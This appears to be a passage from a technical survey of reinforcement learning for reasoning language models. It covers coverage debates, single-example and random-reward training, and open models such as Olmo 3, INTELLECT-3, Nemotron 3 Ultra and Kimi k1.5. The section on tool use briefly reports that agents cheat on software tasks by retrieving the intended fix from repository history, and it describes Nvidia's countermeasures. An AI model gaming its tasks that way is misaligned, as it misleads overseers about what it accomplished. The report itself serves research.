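
After step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems, but on new problems it gained only 3 points and its coverage fell by 4 points.

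In the comparison of six training algorithms, however, the losses in coverage were small and did not occur in every case. All six algorithms slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, and three did so by less than a point on the new competition problems. The evidence that this kind of training adds little coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces coverage.

By contrast, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's examples, scored higher than its base model at every k, as one would expect if it had learned new methods from R1.

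The gain from reinforcement learning still matters. A user who cannot pick out the one right answer among 256 gets nothing from a high pass@256, but benefits directly when pass@1 rises from 10% to 28%. The training runs were also short. The run in the table generated about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model.

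### Problems beyond the base model's reach

The best-known reply, *ProRL*, used much longer training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), *ProRL* extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, notably two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself used reinforcement learning in stages to bring a model to 100% on a family of synthetic problems designed to need unfamiliar strategies.

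Both sides worked with base models whose pretraining data they could not inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own models instead. The models were tiny, with 100 million parameters, and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of several difficulty ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

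Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. It raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on longer problems, but only when the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations also improved results on problems of 15 to 20, where the base model almost always failed. Training problems that were too easy left the model nothing new to discover, and ones that were too hard produced almost no successes to reward.

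A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, the model could not apply its skills there even after reinforcement learning. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest two-operation examples, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting after reinforcement learning.

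Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps were studying different parts of the difficulty range. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming contests well, so reinforcement learning has little left to add there, but it does not cover the puzzles in *ProRL* well. This is the most convincing answer so far, although results from a model of 100 million parameters doing artificial arithmetic are weak evidence of how large either effect would be in a model like R1.

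Two later experiments also indicate that reinforcement learning depends on abilities acquired in earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models to reason forwards, backwards or in either direction at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the mixed model which direction suited which kind of problem. The single-direction models levelled off at about 60% and 50% on harder problems because they had no better strategy to switch to. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

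### Training on one example

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, it should not need many problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer each copy eight times, and trained the model on the results.

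Training on one well-chosen problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set.

Another problem that worked about as well concerns the wind pressure on a sail. The base model could already solve nearly all of it and failed mainly at the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.7. The model soon got the problem right almost every time, but its score on other problems kept rising for over a thousand training steps. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to test problems remained readable.

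A model can hardly learn algebra, geometry and number theory from a single problem involving a cube root. The scores improved partly because the base model had been failing for trivial reasons. On one test problem, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether from one training example or many, to fixing such failures. When they removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more, it still reached 63.4%. A correct reward added about 10 more points, and this is the part of the improvement that looks like better reasoning.

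The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on one example raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on the full set raised it only to 43.2%.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

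| Reward | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one training example | 26.0 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Qwen's gains from random rewards did not carry over to other model families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

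A random reward makes an answer more likely as often as less likely, so on average it should teach the model nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect it does have to clipping in GRPO, which limits increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. This slightly favours whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen, that includes working through problems in the style of computer code, a habit from pretraining.

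Leaked test questions offer a simpler explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of these problems in training. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

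In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that neither explanation is complete. They found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they think the clip's effect is too small for a model to learn anything from it alone. In their view, random rewards damage a strong model less because more of the answers rewarded by chance are correct.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this idea with two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one taken after another 5 billion tokens of more specialised text. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but their results differed. The quality of the answers cannot explain the difference, so the cause must lie in the models themselves, but the dispute is still open.

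The low starting scores are also suspect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, sharply lowers the base model's accuracy, so some training gains probably just undo that drop. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the random rewards, reports that a meaningless prompt raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones and found discrepancies. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training.

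A higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a replication project's training method works. But some of the projects' evidence comes from other models. SimpleRL-Zoo's training also greatly improved Mistral-Small-24B's scores on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size identical training on Countdown, the number puzzle that TinyZero used. Qwen improved far more. Memorised questions cannot explain its advantage, because a program can generate endless new puzzles.

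The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, for example, working backwards means subtracting 25 from 46 to get 21, which is 3 × 7. Qwen showed these habits before any reinforcement learning, while Llama mostly did not.

After fine-tuning on examples that contained the habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when given the same reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen to contain more of this kind of reasoning also brought Llama level with Qwen. A developer can therefore improve an unpromising base model fairly cheaply if they know which habits it lacks.

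### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's "aha moment" became the most famous evidence for the second account, and DeepSeek presented it as proof of the model's "self-evolution".

Base models can also notice a mistake and change course without any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues published a solution by the Qwen2.5-7B base model to an AIME problem about how many of a town's residents own all four of certain items. The model got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and that there must be an error, and started again. Its second attempt led to the false equation 900 = 1924, so it tried a third approach and reached 73, the right answer. However, the final calculation contains two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out, and the researchers picked the example out of 2,048 attempts at each of the hardest questions.

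*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that base models can already perform individual complex reasoning actions. Wang and colleagues counted answers containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" and found some before training began. The number rose late in the run that used one training example and fell slightly in the run that used 1,209 examples, but both runs improved the model's scores about equally. The number of such answers is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

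*DeepSeek-R1* supports a more modest view of what reinforcement learning added than its "aha moment" passage suggests. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics and code in the pretraining data exposed DeepSeek-V3-Base to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". This let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. The paper's conclusion says that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and lists hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute as the means of unlocking it.

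DeepSeek's early attempts with base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, but the company succeeded with much the same method once it had a far stronger base model. This also suggests that much of the ability was already in the base model.

The base model already checked its work sometimes, but R1-Zero learned to do so far more often and to much better effect. The published scores don't show how many of R1-Zero's solutions were beyond the base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base's 15.6% on AIME could mean that it solved the same five problems every time or that it solved nearly every one of the 30 on occasional attempts, and Yue and colleagues tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters.

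## How fully open models did outside contest mathematics

The replication projects mostly advertised their AIME and MATH scores. Four later projects (OpenThoughts, INTELLECT-3, Olmo 3 and Nemotron) published more of their training material and tested their models more widely. Their results suggest that, of o1's abilities, contest mathematics was one of the easiest to reproduce.

| Model | Date of report | Starting point | What the developer published | Models that wrote the reasoning examples |
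|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | June 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Weights and all fine-tuning examples | QwQ-32B |
| INTELLECT-3 | December 2025 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | Weights, software, recipe and training tasks | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | Its own base model | Everything, including the pretraining data | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Its own base model | Weights, recipe, training tasks and much of the data | DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, GPT-OSS, GLM-5, MiniMax and others |

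Only Olmo 3 is fully open in the strict sense. OpenThinker3 and INTELLECT-3 started from other companies' base models, so their developers had no pretraining data to release. Nvidia comes closer with its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised the release of all the weights, the recipes and over 10 trillion tokens of data, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) listed 2.5 trillion new tokens of English web text among the first releases. But according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model's science training partly used "an internal proprietary dataset".

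All four models were trained on text generated by other reasoning models. The teachers named by the developers are open-weight, but closed models may also have contributed. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write the tests that checked Olmo 3's programming examples, and Nvidia used an unnamed "strong model" to produce examples of office work.

### The scores beside o1's

The developers' main results tables compare these models only with other open models, so they don't show how far the models trailed closed models released around the same time. The December 2024 version of o1 is a weaker comparison because it was already six months old when OpenThinker3 appeared and eighteen months old when Nemotron 3 Ultra did.

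| Test | OpenThinker3-7B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0% | 80.6% | 90.8% | – | 79.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.7%; 47.6%* | 56.7% | 74.4% | 87.0% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 51.7%; 68.0%* | 83.3% | 69.3% | 89.0% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | – | – | 70.7% | 48.9% |
| Factual recall | PopQA 18.0%* | PopQA 30.9% | – | OmniScience 24.1% | SimpleQA 47.0% |
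| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.0%* | 68.1% | – | 81.7% | – |

An asterisk marks a score that Ettinger and colleagues measured independently. The other scores are the developers' own, and o1's scores are those DeepSeek quoted when it released R1. The three tests of factual recall have different questions, so their scores are not comparable. The LiveCodeBench figures come from several versions of the test. Olmo 3.1's 83.3% and OpenThinker3's 68.0% are from version 3, while the INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra figures are from version 6.

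Olmo 3.1 slightly outscored o1 on AIME but trailed it by 19 points on GPQA. Differences in testing probably don't explain the GPQA gap, because Ettinger and colleagues measured 61.8% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. INTELLECT-3 beat o1 by nearly 12 points on AIME and roughly matched it on GPQA. Only Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, clearly beat o1 in science. It is also the only one of the four with a published score for software repair.

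### Science and factual recall

The lack of a reliable reward can't explain what held these models back in science, because a multiple-choice science answer is as easy to check as an AIME answer. INTELLECT-3 is a useful test because Zhipu AI, which made its base model, trained its own reasoning model from the same base. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat Zhipu's by 6 points on AIME 2024 and 8 on LiveCodeBench, but by only 1 on GPQA, even though INTELLECT-3's training tasks included 29,300 science problems. INTELLECT-3 also beat DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose reasoning it had been trained to imitate, by 15 points on AIME 2025 but trailed it by 3 on GPQA.

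Olmo 3's training stages show a similar split. After supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference pairs | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
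| LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| IFBench | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| GPQA | 55.7% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 56.7% |
| PopQA | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% | 30.9% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics, logic and instruction-following scores, but the GPQA score hardly changed and the PopQA score fell by 6 points. The training had the model work out answers from information it already contained, and added few new facts.

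Changes to pretraining have a much clearer effect on science and recall. Nvidia took a partly trained base model and continued its pretraining for 100 billion tokens, with and without added questions and answers. The additions raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9% and left mathematics scores about the same. Nvidia had generated them from the training portions of public benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. In a similar experiment, questions made from encyclopedia articles raised the score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%.

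Size helps a model recall facts, but it is not enough. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model beat its 7-billion-parameter one by 7 points on PopQA. However, Nemotron 3 Ultra answered 24.1% of the factual questions in OmniScience correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, with about half as many parameters, answered 39.9% correctly.

Later training can teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Nvidia rewarded Ultra for doing this, and the model's score for avoiding false answers on OmniScience rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 78.7% in the finished version. That was the highest score among the seven models compared; V4 Flash scored 2.8%. Users who need reliable answers may prefer Ultra even though it has less factual knowledge.

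### Whether training on checkable answers carries over

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained OpenThinker3 only on mathematics, programming and science, which makes it a good test of transfer. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes good training examples. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower itself. Discarding wrong answers made no significant difference. Taking 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the training set. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples to produce OpenThinker3.

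Ettinger and colleagues tested the result beside other models of its size. The Olmo column gives their scores for their own model.

| Test | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student | OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.2% | 40.2% | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.0% | 58.8% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| GPQA | 47.6% | 54.4% | 56.6% | 46.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 34.9% | 26.1% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
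| IF-Eval | 51.7% | 59.6% | 42.5% | 88.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 24.0% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 52.1% |

OpenReasoning Nemotron, an earlier Nvidia model, is the best of the four at mathematics and programming but the worst at logic puzzles and following instructions. Logic puzzles have checkable answers and seem close to mathematics, so skill doesn't carry over reliably even between similar subjects.

The GPQA row also contradicts one of OpenThinker3's headline results. Guha and colleagues reported that their model scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond, 20.5 points above the 33.2% they reported for DeepSeek's student. In the independent test, it scored 7 points below the student. DeepSeek had reported 49.1% for the student, so the 33.2% was probably too low, and most of the claimed lead came from how Guha and colleagues ran the test.

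Olmo 3's developers found that a model mostly needs examples of each skill it should have. They fine-tuned an early model on 100,000 reasoning examples from the OpenThoughts collection, and it scored 35.7% on IF-Eval and 19.0% on AlpacaEval. Adding examples of following precise instructions raised IF-Eval to 70.4%, while adding ordinary conversations instead raised AlpacaEval to 38.5%. The MATH score stayed between 74% and 75% in both cases.

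Instruction following improves readily because a program can check many instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. Olmo 3.1 scored 68.1% on IFBench, compared with 37.3% for Qwen 3 32B, but this gap probably overstates its advantage. Olmo 3.1's training prompts used constraints from the researchers who created IFBench, so it had trained on similar tasks. On the older IF-Eval, it led by 7 points.

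Long reinforcement learning did not help with conversational replies, whose quality no program can judge. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score fell as training went on, back to its level after fine-tuning. Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning on questions in subjects such as the humanities and sociology improved its model in every field, including mathematics and science, but it gives no separate figures for that stage.

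### Tool use and long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Training an agent by reinforcement learning requires environments. Each environment consists of a task, the software the model acts in and a program that scores the outcome. A mathematics problem needs only a few lines of code, while a software bug needs a working copy of the project with everything installed, and the model may take 200 turns before the project's tests determine whether it earns a reward.

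Senghaas and colleagues kept over 20,000 such installations ready for INTELLECT-3 and ran more than 4,000 isolated machines at once just to test its answers to short programming problems. They say the model surpasses much larger ones on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks", but their results table includes no agentic test.

Agents also find ways to cheat. The history of a public software project often contains the fix that the model is supposed to write, so Nvidia deleted every later change from each copy and blocked the commands that could download them again.

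The table shows the effect of this work on Ultra's scores at successive stages. The last column gives the best result among six open-weight rivals, all tested by Nvidia.

| Test | Task | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Finished model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 63.5% | 65.8% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| TauBench Telecom | Help a simulated customer, using tools | 55.7% | 82.7% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
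| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 14.3% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 61.3% |
| GDPval | Produce professional documents | 23.2% | 28.9% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Write short programs | 85.5% | 87.4% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer very hard expert questions | 19.7% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 62.3% | 78.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |

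Ultra matched the best open-weight model at following instructions and was 3.5 points behind at writing short programs. It trailed by 5 to 8 points in software repair, customer service and office work, by 11 points on expert questions and by 17 points in web research.

The gains between the reinforcement learning column and the finished model come from a further stage that Nvidia calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Nvidia had found that in a single run covering many fields, each field contributed too few examples to any one update. It therefore trained more than ten specialist versions of Ultra, for software, search, chat and so on. The main model then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist scored every token:

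Aₜ = ln π_teacher(yₜ) − ln π_student(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the t-th token, and the two terms are the logarithms of the probabilities that the specialist and the main model gave it. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the main model 0.3, the advantage is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training makes the token more likely. As in ordinary distillation, the main model gets feedback on every token, but here it writes the text itself.

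This worked well for tasks where the main model already took roughly the right steps. It closed 88% of the gap between the main model and the specialist on software repair, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. Nvidia's explanation is that the science specialist had learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro's text, and the main model used these so rarely that it could not be scored on them.

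Ultra's GDPval score depends heavily on the unnamed strong model. Ultra scored 46.7% after a short round of fine-tuning on data like the specialist's, which included the strong model's work, and 35.3% without that round. The specialist had also learned from the strong model, so the strong model influenced even the lower score.

### Results on fresh problems

Guha and colleagues set four tests aside until they had finished choosing their training data. OpenThinker3 did well on the three that resembled its training. On one of these, a university-run mathematics tournament from February 2025, it scored 42.7%, while DeepSeek's distilled model scored 25.0%. On the fourth test, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, slightly below the 12.7% of the Qwen model it started from.

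Nvidia held back two agentic tests and ran them only once, after it had finished Ultra. On PinchBench, which tests programming agents, Ultra scored 90.0% against 91.3% for the best rival. On ProfBench, a set of professional research tasks, it scored 56.0% against 59.9%. Ultra trailed by less on these two tests than on most of those Nvidia had tracked during development, which is good evidence that its general skill as an agent is real.

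Ultra also did well at olympiad proofs. It earned 41 of 42 points on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad using DeepSeek's published method of generating, checking and refining proofs, with 128 initial attempts per problem. In September 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) released two more versions of Ultra trained for such proofs. It also released their training data, 200 new olympiad problems, and the proofs the team submitted to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Research-level science was much harder. On CritPt, a set of problems in the style of unpublished physics research, Ultra scored 3.1% and the best rival scored 14.0%.

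### Whether the gap is compute or method

The best reason to blame compute is that two of the projects stopped while their models were still improving. Ettinger and colleagues ended Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning at 2,300 steps because they had run out of compute, and Senghaas and colleagues saw no plateau in INTELLECT-3's scores either. INTELLECT-3 had already used a lot of compute. The team had 512 Nvidia H200 processors for two months, or about 750,000 processor-hours if it used them constantly. That is five times the total DeepSeek reported for R1 and R1-Zero, and the chips were newer, though the INTELLECT-3 figure includes experiments. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

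Engineering also takes a large share of the effort. Nvidia's reinforcement learning jobs at times used over 3,000 processors and could take 25 to 49 minutes to start. Of the software failures, 56% were in the programs that generate text and 36% were in the isolated machines and tools. Placing cooperating processors in the same rack made the whole system 20% faster. A small team could understand all of these fixes but might not have enough staff to find them.

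But Nvidia has plenty of processors and engineers, and Ultra still trailed. DeepSeek V4 Flash is about half Ultra's size and uses a quarter as many parameters per token, yet it beat Ultra by 3 points in software repair and 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Better pretraining data or methods unknown to outsiders could explain this. Nvidia also had to shorten Ultra's pretraining to 20 trillion tokens after the run became unstable, and never found the cause.

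The training method also made a measurable difference within Olmo 3. Further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen 3 32B made the model worse. Ettinger and colleagues then paired the same kind of reasoning with much worse answers from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the Qwen 3 32B text, which raised its AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points. They published this method, but a closed company could have similar ones that it hasn't disclosed.

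For agentic work, compute and engineering seem the more likely explanation, because published methods produced large gains wherever a developer could afford the environments. The evidence is weaker for science and recall, where pretraining data matters most and companies disclose the least about that data. None of the four projects shows how far an open team could get without help from stronger models. Even Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning, start from a base model whose late pretraining data included reasoning traces.

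## Who else arrived at the method, and whether it was a secret

The open projects all had access to DeepSeek's paper, and most also had access to its models. The companies that released reasoning models before 20 January 2025 had only OpenAI's remarks about o1 and their own experiments, so their results are better evidence on whether OpenAI had a secret that others could not easily find.

| Date | Model | What the developer disclosed |
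|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, two graphs and eight sample chains |
| 16 November 2024 | k0-math (Moonshot AI) | Scores, a demonstration and an emphasis on reinforcement learning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Full chains of thought for users, and accuracy at different lengths; no paper |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Weights and a list of faults; no account of the training |
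| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | Chains of thought for users; almost nothing about the training |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | A detailed paper; no weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A detailed paper and the weights |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | Large-scale reinforcement learning; no paper |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Chains of thought for users; no training recipe |

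The three November models came out within twelve days of each other and performed about equally well. KrASIA (2024) reported that k0-math reached 83% of o1-mini's AIME score in Moonshot's own tests. That would be about 53% if o1-mini scored 63.6%, the figure Moonshot listed later. DeepSeek's preview scored 52.5% and QwQ scored 50.0%. All three were therefore within one question of each other and slightly ahead of o1-preview, which scored 44.6%.

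DeepSeek's preview also reproduced the pattern in one of OpenAI's two graphs. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 21% when it used under 1,000 tokens to 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. The model was built on a smaller base model than the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5, and it trailed o1-preview in science, logic puzzles and one of two programming tests.

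Alibaba warned that QwQ could switch languages unexpectedly and reason in circles. R1-Zero also mixed languages, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two were trained similarly. s1 was trained on output from the first version of Google's Flash Thinking. Google reported that an updated version from 21 January 2025 scored 73.3% on AIME 2024. That is close to the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1 the previous September.

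### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

Moonshot, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, described how it trained its reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained the model on text and images, fine-tuned it as an ordinary assistant, fine-tuned it again on long chains of thought, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The second round of fine-tuning was a warm-up for reinforcement learning. Moonshot used carefully written prompts to produce long solutions to a small set of questions and kept the solutions it could verify. These included planning, checking earlier steps, reflecting on mistakes and trying alternative approaches. The model was therefore trained on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning began, whereas R1-Zero had only whatever examples were in its pretraining data.

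Moonshot chose the questions for reinforcement learning partly to make it harder for the model to earn rewards by guessing. It excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It also had a model guess each answer without reasoning and dropped any question that the model got right within eight tries. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept multiple-choice science questions.

Kimi Team and colleagues observed that the partial solutions in a tree search and the verdicts on them are all text. A model can therefore write down an idea, note that it looks wrong and try another, all in a single sequence. A longer text allows more searching, as more branches do in a tree search. This method needs no separate program to manage the branches, but the text must be long enough to include the failed attempts.

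Moonshot therefore trained with a context of up to 128,000 tokens, counting the question and everything the model had written so far. The company had built its business on handling long texts, and its first chatbot, in October 2023, accepted 200,000 characters. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had called long text the first step in the company's plan, and told KrASIA that mathematical models and deep reasoning were the second.

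**Updating the model.** For each question, the model writes several answers, and each contributes the following to the change in the parameters:

(rⱼ − r̄) × ∇ ln π_θ(yⱼ|x) − (τ/2) × ∇ [ ln( π_θ(yⱼ|x) / π_ref(yⱼ|x) ) ]²

Here x is the question, yⱼ is the j-th answer with its chain of thought, rⱼ is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the group. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the expression after it fastest. π_θ is the current model, π_ref is the version at the start of the round, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that version.

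Suppose again that 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so a right answer has a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. GRPO divides both weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 and keeps the three-to-one ratio. Moonshot left out that division, and Dr. GRPO's developers recommended removing it two months later. Moonshot also used the squared penalty instead of GRPO's clip to discourage large changes.

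Moonshot trained its model without a value function, which judges unfinished reasoning. DeepSeek had found it hard to train a model to do this, and Moonshot argued that even a perfect judge could do harm. A value function gives a mistaken step a lower value than a correct one, so training discourages the mistake. But a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it has practised a skill it needs on harder problems. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces the whole chain of reasoning, including the correction.

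Moonshot's argument is plausible, but it does not rule out every use of a value function. Open-Reasoner-Zero later matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result using a value function with λ set to 1.0, which avoids most of the problem Moonshot described.

**Limiting length.** Moonshot found that answers grew very long during training, which made them expensive. It added a length reward that compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group:

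bᵢ = 0.5 − (lengthᵢ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer receives bᵢ, while a wrong answer receives bᵢ if it is negative and zero otherwise. If a group's answers have 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, the length reward is +0.5, 0 and −0.5 for right answers, and 0, 0 and −0.5 for wrong ones. Moonshot multiplied the length reward by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness. The company left it out at first because it slowed early training, and introduced it later. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that a round of training for shorter responses cut the number of tokens by about 20% on AIME 2024 and 10% on MATH-500.

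Moonshot used partial rollouts to keep very long answers from holding up a whole batch. It limited how much of an answer the model could write in one round, saved the unfinished text and continued it in the next. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, for example, a 100,000-token answer would take seven rounds, and shorter answers could go into training in the meantime. The drawback is that different versions of the model write different parts of the same answer. The system also stopped answers early when it detected repeated text.

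Moonshot used a learned model to check mathematics answers, though it did not use a process reward model. The checker compared the final answer with the reference, since the same formula can be written in many ways. In manual spot checks, a version that gave its verdict directly was right about 84.4% of the time. Moonshot used a version that reasoned first, which was right 98.5% of the time.

The finished Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, against o1's 74.4% and 94.8%. It trailed o1 on LiveCodeBench, 62.5% to 67.2%. Moonshot used o1's September scores, while DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version, which scored 79.2% on AIME. Kimi k1.5's AIME score falls between those two o1 scores and differs from each by less than one question.

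### Kimi k1.5 compared with R1

| | Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Long solutions obtained with prompts | None for R1-Zero; thousands of edited solutions, mostly from R1-Zero, for R1 |
| How an answer's reward counts | Relative to the group average | Relative to the group average, divided by the standard deviation |
| Check on mathematics answers | A learned model compares them with the reference | Mostly a program |
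| Tree search, value function or process reward model | None | None |
| Answer length | Penalised after the early part of training | Not penalised |
| Length limit | 128,000 tokens of context | 32,768 tokens per answer, and 65,536 late in R1-Zero's training |
| Input | Text and images | Text |
| AIME 2024 | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Public access | Chatbot | Chatbot, paid interface and weights |

Judging by the table, Moonshot and DeepSeek appear to have used similar core training methods. Both companies sampled several answers, scored the result, compared each answer with the group average and let the model organise its own reasoning. Most of the differences concern cost, length or the kind of product each company wanted. The Decoder's *Chinese OpenAI o1 challenger Kimi k1.5 now available as free web version* (2025), however, describes Moonshot's approach as significantly different from DeepSeek's.

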